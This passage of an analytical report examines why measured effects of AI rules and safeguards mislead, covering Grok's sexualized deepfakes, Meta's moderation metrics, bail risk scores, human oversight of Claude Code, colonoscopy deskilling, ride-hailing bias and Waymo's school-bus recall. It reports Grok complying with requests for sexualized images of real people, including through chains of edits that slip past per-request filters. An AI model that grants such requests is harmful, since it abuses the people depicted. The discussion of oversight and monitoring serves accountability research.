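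Fontana and colleagues studied ordinary use of the public account some weeks later. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they used ten research accounts to collect the latest Grok exchanges at random times of day, about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still retrievable in 50,041. An open model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. A human annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the image and may have consented.

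The missing pictures could not change the result much, because the share would have been below 6% even if all 1,436 irretrievable conversations had contained such an image. The use of a single annotator is a larger worry, because three researchers who labelled a test sample sometimes disagreed about what counted as intimate or whether the person was real.

The confirmed cases continued throughout the five weeks, with the daily share mostly in the low single digits and one peak just above 6%. Most involved a combination of edits, some of which would look harmless on their own, so a filter that judges each request by its wording would miss many of them. Nine of the 839 people who obtained such images were responsible for a fifth of the cases. Suspending those nine accounts promptly might have prevented many of those cases, even if the model still complied with such requests.

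### Why the figures do not form a trend

The main results, in date order, are 65%, 82%, 67% and 3%, but each percentage measures something different. They therefore don't show that the problem grew after X restricted Grok, or that it later almost vanished.

| Measurement | Dates | Product | Share of what? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Grok on X | All sampled images, counting any sexualized picture of a person | 65% of 20,000 |
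| Reuters, before and after asking for comment | 14–16 and 27–28 January | Grok chatbot | Test prompts that asked for a sexualized image without consent | 45 of 55, then 29 of 43 |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Public Grok account on X | Conversations with an image, counting explicit requests about real people that Grok granted | 1,526 of 50,041 |

The Reuters figures show how often Grok complied with abusive requests. The other figures also depend on how often users made such requests, so a high compliance rate can coexist with a low share of abusive images. Suppose that 45 of every 1,000 image requests are abusive, and that Grok grants two-thirds of those and all of the other 955. Then 30 of the 985 images it makes are abusive, or 3%. The late-January result from Reuters and the later result from Fontana and colleagues would be consistent even if the safeguards had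 not changed in between.

The two figures also differ because the teams used different definitions. A picture of an invented person in swimwear counted towards the 65% but could not count towards the 3%, so the teams would have reported very different shares even if they had studied the same images from the same day. Fontana and colleagues say they have no comparable data from before the limits and cannot tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed level.

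The number of sexualized images that Grok posted publicly almost certainly fell in January, because Conger and colleagues saw the total number of images drop after the first limit, and Reuters found that the public account was no longer producing sexualized images in such large numbers. But nobody outside the company can say by how much the number fell, or how many people moved to the app. The finding from February and March shows that the public account still made such images weeks after X said it had blocked them.

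In June 2026, WIRED found that Grok's platform still hosted explicit deepfakes of prominent women, and xAI removed the links, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). An image can stay online long after someone makes it, so this finding is better evidence of how well existing images were being removed than of what the generator would produce that month.

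### What a sound comparison would have needed

A good study would have applied the same definition of an abusive image to random samples of Grok's output from before and after each limit. It would have sampled the public account, the app and the website separately, because a ban in one place can push users to another. It would also have reported the number of abusive images as well as their share of output. If a paywall cuts abusive and other requests alike by 90%, the number of abusive images falls by 90% but their share stays the same.

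Testers could have measured the safeguards directly by sending the same set of requests to every product before 9 January, between the two limits and after 14 January, from countries with and without the legal block. They would have repeated each request several times to measure ordinary variation. But public anger and falling curiosity could have reduced abuse without any new safeguard, so the researchers would also have wanted a comparison group, perhaps users in products or countries that a limit did not cover. Estimating delayed effects takes additional methods.

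Most of this requires data that X holds. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must give qualified researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks. Fontana and colleagues applied in late 2025 to study Grok, but X turned them down, so they collected the data themselves, probably in breach of X's rules. X also rejected a June 2025 request from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, for data on tools that create fake nudes. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the rejection was a standard text that other applicants had also received.

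The same law requires platforms to assess their own risks every year, and X had published three such reports. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of them mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X may dispute this, and the European Commission, which announced an investigation on 26 January 2026, had not settled the matter by early December. Still, X could complete a yearly assessment without covering the feature that caused the harm.

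### Meta's looser moderation

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved in the opposite direction and published regular figures on the results. In January 2025 it announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and high-severity content, and that it would rely more on user reports for lesser violations. It said it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong. Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

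Raising a filter's threshold for removing posts reduces mistaken removals but predictably leaves up more posts that break the rules. For example, a filter might remove 100 posts, 85 of them correctly. With a higher threshold, it might remove only 50, 47 of them correctly. Mistakes fall from 15 to 3, and precision, the share of removals that are correct, rises from 85% to 94%. But 38 more posts that break the rules now stay up, and neither the mistake count nor precision includes them. Meta uses a separate measure, prevalence, to estimate how often people see violating content. A prevalence of 0.09% means that about nine of every 10,000 views are of violating content.

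The category that changed most was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation | Meta's figures on mistaken removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Baseline | 10–20% of removals in December |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and its efforts to reduce mistakes | US mistakes down by half |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the effort began |
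| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology | Steady, apart from a brief surge |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram |

A company that removes less content makes fewer mistakes even if its error rate stays the same, so the fall in US mistakes may not mean that Meta's decisions became more accurate. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million in the first quarter of the new policy, and that its removals of hateful content reached their lowest level since 2018. SMEX argues that the numbers improved partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

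Error rates give the objection some support. Meta's first worldwide precision figures, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), imply that about one removal in ten was still wrong. That is at the low end of the range Meta gave for December 2024, though the comparison is rough because the December estimate left out action against large spam attacks. Mistakes remained common in absolute terms, at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. By mid-2026, error rates had fallen somewhat further, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

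Each of Meta's reports describes the prevalence of harmful content as stable in most areas and then lists exceptions. The reports usually compare prevalence with the previous reporting period, so a longer rise is easy to miss. The reported prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Bullying and harassment rose much less at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and Meta attributed that rise to a spike in March.

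The loosened moderation probably caused part of the rise in violent content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase to the changes and mentions new measures to counter it, and Meta had little reason to blame its own policy without cause. It is unclear how much of the later rise was real, because in the third quarter Meta changed how it trained its reviewers, which altered how they labelled the samples behind the prevalence estimates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) then announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards.

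Meta was also bringing newer AI into enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that such systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also credits language models for a fall in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. It may well be right, but enforcement and measurement changed at about the same time. If similar models do both jobs, content they fail to recognise could escape removal and also be left out of the prevalence estimate.

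Another limitation of prevalence is that it counts only what the current rules forbid. In January 2025 Meta also rewrote its hate speech policy to permit some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had banned, Engadget reports. Such posts could become more common without raising the measured prevalence of hate speech. Someone tracking harm rather than compliance would have to keep applying the old definition alongside the new one.

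Meta writes the rules, draws the samples, trains the people or models that label them, and decides what to publish. Engadget observed that the company did not explain how it calculated the first 50% cut in mistakes. Its figures are still useful and include some unflattering results, such as a software bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals. But Meta moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports in 2026, so outsiders now wait longer to learn of such problems.

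An outside auditor with access to the samples could resolve some of the uncertainty with little work by having the retrained reviewers relabel a batch of posts from before the change. The difference between the old and new labels would show how much of the reported rise in violent content came from the change in labelling alone.

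## How users adapt, and how retraining feeds on their behaviour

An AI system's effects can change even when the provider leaves the model alone and the company keeps its policy, because people learn to work with the system or around it. Judges may go back to deciding as they did before they received risk scores. Programmers may let a software agent act without their prior approval. Doctors who are used to computer assistance may do worse without it. Drivers who can no longer discriminate at one step of a transaction may do so at the next. An audit of the software alone would miss these changes.

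### Judges who went back to old habits

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, the conditions on which a defendant can leave jail before trial. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges could still decide against it.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the law professor Megan Stevenson, traces what happened next using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. The effect was larger for defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk, and it soon wore off. More than half of it had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

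If the law had at first changed 10 bail decisions in every 100, it would have been changing fewer than 5 by 2016. Someone who evaluated it only in its first months would have overestimated its lasting effect by a factor of two or more. An auditor who checked only whether judges received the scores could have missed the decline. The Intercept reports that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

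The decline is easier to establish than its cause. The law applied across the state at once, so there were no Kentucky courts without mandatory scores for comparison. Over five years the mix of cases changes and new judges take office, and Kentucky also switched scoring tools in 2013. A statewide average would look much the same whether individual judges had returned to their old habits or new judges had never adopted the scores. Ashley Spalding, of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also saw judges overriding the tool, which supports the explanation from habit but does not show how much of the decline habit accounts for.

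The decline does not prove that decisions got worse either, since a judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, so people who weigh liberty and public safety differently could disagree about whether the original effect was worth preserving.

### Programmers who stopped approving each step

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs software for users. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how both habits vary with experience, using data on people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

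Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.) Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. New users check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

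This is a reasonable reading, but the data do not show whether experienced users catch as many mistakes as new users do. Users may interrupt to stop a damaging command, or just because the agent is slow, which was the reason in 17% of the cases the company classified. The relevant safety measure is the share of harmful actions that users stop in time. Researchers could measure it by planting known errors in test sessions and comparing how many new and experienced users catch.

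The cause of the shift is also uncertain. A user who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differ from people who tried the product a few times and left, so the curve could rise with experience even if no individual user had become more trusting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the early caution may reflect the default setting.

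Some of the added trust may also be deserved. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A rising approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are sensibly relying more on a tool that has improved or dangerously relying more on one that hasn't.

The shift matters for any rule that requires human oversight of agents. An auditor who observed users in their first weeks would find manual approval in most sessions and might report that people check the agent's actions, but the same users could be working quite differently six months later. Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, saying that this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the product and has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument has some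 force, because people who must approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading them. Interrupting the agent, however, works only if the user can still undo or limit the damage. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but a rule on human oversight may exist mainly for those actions.

In the same sample, people appeared to supervise difficult work less closely. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in highly complex ones. A language model classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. An auditor who tested oversight only on simple tasks would overestimate it on complex ones, where mistakes are likely to be hardest to spot.

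### Doctors working without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against bowel cancer.

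Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

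The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to assistance become less motivated and less focused when they work alone.

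The study has no control group of doctors who never used AI, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme midway through it, on 1 January 2022. The suspension freed capacity at the four centres, which took more patients from their waiting lists and performed almost twice as many of the examinations the study covered. The later patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Doctors may also have worked at a different pace, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

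The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest declines, as would happen if they had had an unusually good few months before the tool arrived. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, and lists time trends, a changing mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations for the Polish result.

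Pedersen, Mori and colleagues ran a longer study at three Norwegian clinics, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped using it. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means doctors were less likely to find something after exposure to AI than before.

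| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Unassisted work after exposure | On days without AI, while AI was still in use on other days | After the clinics had removed AI | After the clinics had removed AI |
| Detection without AI, before exposure | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
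| Odds ratio before adjusting for patients (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The Norwegian study found no significant loss of skill in either group. The Polish odds ratio of 0.70 lies below both Norwegian intervals, so the Norwegian doctors are unlikely to have had a lasting loss as large as the apparent Polish one. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tools and outcome measures, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

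Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the tool, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the tool is gone. In that case the doctors would have lost attention rather than skill, and a hospital would need to change how they work on days without AI rather than retrain them. For a hospital that uses AI every day and occasionally loses it to an outage, the Polish study is probably the closer guide.

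The Polish figures also point to a difficulty in testing the tool itself. After its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations on days with AI. This was about 3 points higher than on days without AI, but about 3 points lower than before the tool arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. But if AI caused a real decline in unassisted work, an auditor who compared days with and without AI would credit the tool with a benefit that came partly from doctors getting worse at working without it. The auditor would need a measurement from before the introduction to notice this.

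### Drivers who cancelled instead of declining

Early studies of ride-hailing apps found racial bias similar to that in traditional taxis. Several platforms responded by removing information about a rider's race and gender from the request that drivers see. Drivers saw the rider's picture only after accepting, but could still cancel.

Mejia and Parker (2020), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested this safeguard with a field experiment on a major platform in Washington, DC. They requested rides under names commonly associated with white or Black Americans and varied the profile pictures. They added a rainbow filter to some pictures to signal support for LGBT rights. The experiment ran from early October to mid-November 2018, according to *New research finds racial bias in rideshare platforms* (2020).

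Drivers showed no bias when accepting requests, so the safeguard worked at that step. But they then cancelled on about 8% of minority riders and about 3% of white riders, according to *Racial and LGBT bias persists in ridesharing drivers despite mitigation efforts* (2020), a summary from Mejia's university. Riders with the rainbow filter also had more cancellations, while gender made no detectable difference. Higher peak fares reduced the racial gap but not the gap for LGBT supporters. An earlier account that the researchers wrote for LSE, based on a 2018 version of the paper, reports 1,600 ride requests and a cancellation rate "nearly twice" as high for minorities, so the direction of the bias is more certain than its size.

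An auditor who examined only requests would have passed the platform, and one who counted completed matches might have done the same. If drivers accepted every request, 97 of 100 white riders and 92 of 100 minority riders would keep their first driver. The impact ratio would be 0.92/0.97 = 0.95, far above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, even though minority riders were more than twice as likely to have a driver cancel. Cancelling after accepting may also do more harm than declining the request. In the LSE account, the researchers point out that a rider whose driver cancels has already waited and must start again.

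Because the researchers assigned names and pictures at random, the study is good evidence that these features caused the difference in cancellations, but weaker evidence that the safeguard moved bias from one step to the other. The experiment began after the platform had changed what drivers saw, so the researchers had no earlier measurement of cancellations by the same method. Drivers may have cancelled on minority riders just as often before the change. In that case the safeguard reduced discrimination at one step without affecting the other, which would be a better result than displacement. Researchers would have needed to measure both steps before and after the change to tell which happened.

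Mejia and Parker propose that platforms track whom each driver cancels on and send fewer requests to drivers who show bias. At the rates above, a driver matched with 50 minority riders would cancel on about four of them instead of one or two. About 6% of unbiased drivers would also cancel on four or more by chance, so a platform would need a lot of data on each driver to penalise anyone fairly. It could detect a gap across thousands of drivers much sooner.

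### When a model learns from behaviour it has changed

Retraining can carry these changes in behaviour into the model and so create a feedback loop. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical account of such loops. They call a prediction "performative" if using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. A traffic forecast can do this, because drivers who hear that a road will be congested may avoid it.

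Let θ stand for the model, or more exactly for the numbers that training sets. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. Here the source depends on the model in use, so D(θ) stands for the distribution of data that people generate once model θ is in operation. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), gives the penalty for the model's error on a data point z. A developer who retrains on data gathered under the current model chooses

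θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over data z from D(θ(now))

The data come from the old model's deployment, but the new model will face D(θ(next)), which may be different. The mismatch disappears at a *performatively stable point*, a model θ* for which

θ* = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over data z from D(θ*)

A developer who deploys θ*, collects the resulting data and retrains will get θ* back.

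Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model: if two models differ by some amount, the data distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. (The distance between distributions here is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the points on average to turn one distribution into the other.) The second quantity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The third, β, is a maximum for how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

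ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. This guarantee allows people's behaviour to respond to the model, but not too strongly. If ε is γ/β or larger, the guarantee no longer holds, and in some cases retraining never settles.

### A worked example

Suppose a police force predicts how many incidents its officers will record in a district each week and sends extra patrols in proportion to the prediction. Without extra patrols, officers would record 10 incidents on average. The extra patrols notice incidents that would otherwise go unrecorded, and each additional predicted incident adds half an incident to the records on average. If the prediction is θ, officers record 10 + 0.5θ incidents on average.

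The developer trains the first model on data from before the patrols, and it predicts 10 incidents. The police act on that prediction and record 15. The developer retrains the model on the new records, it predicts 15, and the cycle continues.

| Model | Prediction (θ) | Average recorded in use (10 + 0.5θ) | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| After one retraining | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
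| After two | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| After three | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |
| Stable point | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The stable point solves θ = 10 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 20. If the developer minimises squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition for convergence is that ε is less than 1. Here ε is 0.5, and the distance between θ and the stable point halves in every round.

An auditor who tests the original model on the original data will find no average error, since the model predicts 10 and the average is 10. In use, the same model's prediction is too low by 5, a third of what officers record. Keeping the original data as a permanent benchmark would be worse, because it would rank the models in the reverse order of their accuracy in use. The stable model, the only one in the table that is right in practice, would appear to be wrong by 10.

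However, accuracy at the stable point does not make the system fair or useful. Half of the 20 incidents are in the records only because the force sent extra patrols. A neighbouring district with the same amount of crime and no extra patrols would have 10 recorded incidents. If the force treated the records as a measure of crime, it would conclude that the first district was twice as dangerous. An audit of predictive accuracy, even on fresh data, would support that conclusion.

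A stronger response would keep the predictions from settling. If each predicted incident led to 1.2 more in the records, retraining would raise the prediction from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and so on, until the force had no more officers to send. If patrols prevented incidents instead of recording more of them, the average might be 10 − 0.5θ. The prediction would then swing from 10 to 5 to 7.5 to 6.25 and settle near 6.7. An auditor would find the prediction too low after the first retraining and too high after the second.

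In this basic form, the theory assumes that people respond fully before each retraining and that their response depends only on the current model. Kentucky's judges took years to drift back, so a developer who had retrained on their early decisions would have learned from behaviour that was about to change anyway. Developers also seldom know ε, and to estimate it they must observe how people respond to more than one model. A one-off audit examines the response to a single model, so an auditor cannot use it to determine whether the loop will settle, oscillate or diverge.

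A hiring tool retrained on recruiters' decisions can compound its early errors. If recruiters mostly follow its scores, a group that the first model underrated will get fewer interviews, and the next model will learn from records in which recruiters seemed to prefer other candidates. Even if the company retrained on job performance instead, it would have no performance data on people it never hired. Facchini cites research by Zhou and colleagues (2024) showing that measuring bias once misses how it accumulates through such loops. Monitoring does not automatically solve the problem either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 87 papers and three workshops for NIST, lists capturing feedback loops between people and AI among the unsolved difficulties.

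### Clinical scores that change their own outcomes

In medicine, a useful prediction should often turn out wrong, because doctors use it to lower the risk it identifies. Suppose a score correctly identifies 1,000 hospital patients who each have a 30% chance of deteriorating under ordinary care. Without the score, about 300 would deteriorate. Doctors who see the score treat these patients early and halve the risk, so only about 150 do. An auditor who compares predictions with outcomes will find that the score overstates the risk by a factor of two, even though it was accurate for patients under ordinary care.

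The auditor's report could then lead to harm. If the hospital retrains the score on the new outcomes, similar patients will be rated at 15%. Doctors may then stop giving them early treatment, and their risk would return to 30%.

With a fixed treatment threshold, retraining can cycle indefinitely. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, and the true risk is 30% without treatment and 15% with it, a prediction of 30% leads to treatment and an observed risk of 15%. The retrained model then predicts 15%, doctors withhold treatment, and the observed risk returns to 30%. No prediction is stable, because predictions of 20% or more lead to an observed risk of 15%, while lower predictions lead to 30%. The theorem on convergence does not apply, because a tiny change in the prediction near the threshold causes a large change in outcomes.

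Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) analyse models that harm patients and still perform well after deployment. Suppose a hospital has two equal groups of seriously ill patients and has given all of them intensive treatment in the past. In group A, 40 of every 100 patients died, and in group B, 10 of every 100 died. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 40% risk of death for group A and 10% for group B. The hospital then reserves intensive treatment for patients with good prospects, so group A no longer receives it. But the treatment had been helping group A a great deal, and without it 80 of every 100 patients in that group die.

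The AUC, a common measure of a model's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In this example the AUC rises from 0.70 before the new policy to 0.85 after it. The model appears to have improved because the policy pushed the two groups' outcomes further apart, and in doing so caused 40 additional deaths per 100 patients in group A.

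At first, a calibration check, which compares predicted with observed risk, would reveal a change, since the model predicted a 40% risk of death for group A and 80% died. Retraining removes this warning, because the new model predicts 80%, the hospital continues to withhold treatment, and 80% die. Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of outcome a stable point. An auditor at this point would find the model accurate, and doctors would have what looked like good evidence that treating group A was hopeless.

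Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that good calibration both before and after deployment is a questionable reason to favour a model meant to guide treatment. If patients with a score of 30% had a 30% risk before doctors used the model and still have a 30% risk afterwards, using the model has not changed their average outcome. It might still have spared some of them unnecessary treatment or saved money.

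The same reasoning complicates automatic monitoring. A statistical alarm that compares predictions with outcomes could go off because treatment had worked, and fail to go off in the hospital that had retrained its model on untreated patients. To tell these situations apart, an auditor needs to know not just the predictions and outcomes, but also who received treatment and how those patients would have fared without it.

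The most direct way to find out is a randomised comparison. A hospital can show the score to doctors for some patients and withhold it for others, then compare deaths or complications between the two groups. Such a trial measures the governance outcome, the effect of using the score, rather than how well the score predicts. It also supplies data from patients whose care the score did not influence, which the developer can use for retraining. The ethical objection is that patients may die if a hospital withholds a score that works, and this objection grows stronger as evidence of benefit accumulates. Where a hospital cannot randomise, analysts can record every treatment and try to estimate what would have happened without it. That estimate is reliable only if the records show why doctors treated some patients and not others, and doctors often act on unrecorded information.

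## The delay between a public rule and its measured effect

A rule on an AI system seldom has a measurable effect on the day a legislature passes it. The law may come into force later, companies need time to change their products, people need time to respond, and somebody has to collect the data. Anyone who evaluates the rule too early may conclude that it failed when its effect has barely begun.

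### Stages of the delay

Suppose a city limits how much interview rates can differ between groups at companies that use a hiring tool. The rule passes through six stages before anyone can say whether it worked.

| Stage | What happens | What can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The city council passes the rule | Drafting, lobbying and votes |
| Legal application | The rule becomes binding | A later start date, or a postponement |
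| Company compliance | The employer changes its prompts, pass marks or supplier | Unclear wording, weak enforcement, engineering work |
| Changed system behaviour | The tool shortlists different people | A gradual roll-out, or a fix that misses part of the fault |
| Changed outcomes | Recruiters interview different people | Old habits, or few vacancies |
| Data | Somebody collects and publishes the interview rates | Small samples, annual reporting, confidentiality |

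The wait between a rule's adoption and its application can alone last a year. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images when somebody reports them. It became law in May 2025, but the removal duty began only on 19 May 2026, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026). New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 well after adopting it, and the EU has postponed parts of its AI Act.

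Companies may also act before a rule applies. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, changed its policies five days before the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If an evaluator measures from the date the rule applies, the "before" data will already include part of the effect, and the rule will look weaker than it was.

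### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo runs driverless taxis. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. Waymo's cars began to break this rule in a new way after a routine software release.

Waymo's cars already had features meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software classified them as being in its way. Waymo explained this in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An auditor who tested the cars in July could not have found this fault, because it appeared only with the new release.

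Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned from the media about a car that drove around a bus in Atlanta on the same day, close to children getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

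The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all its buses, but its drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. The district reviewed its footage only because of the Georgia case, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports. It found 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The cameras had been recording since the first day of school, so much of the detection delay occurred because nobody was checking the footage.

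Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to hold a recall, and on 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The company had therefore finished the repair more than three weeks before the filing. An evaluator who used the filing date as the start of the remedy would have wrongly counted those weeks as time before the fix.

### Incidents after the fix

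Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that the updates were in place. In a memo of 20 November, the district counted five violations since that letter, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Most or all of the five probably happened during the roll-out, perhaps in cars that still had the old software, so they are weak evidence that the updates don't work.

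Later cases are stronger evidence. The district had issued its 20th citation by 1 December, according to a CBS report cited in *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* (The Truth About Cars). In early December, Waymo spent four hours testing two cars around seven of the district's buses, but two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026, the count had reached 24.

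The fix may have corrected the fault it targeted but left other causes in place. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the faulty release, so its explanation left out at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations. A case on 12 January also had a different cause. The car correctly stopped for the bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because a person gave the wrong answer.

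The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, had opened its own inquiry in January. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers do break the rule often. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But comparing the two groups fairly requires knowing how many times each encountered a stopped bus, which neither figure shows.

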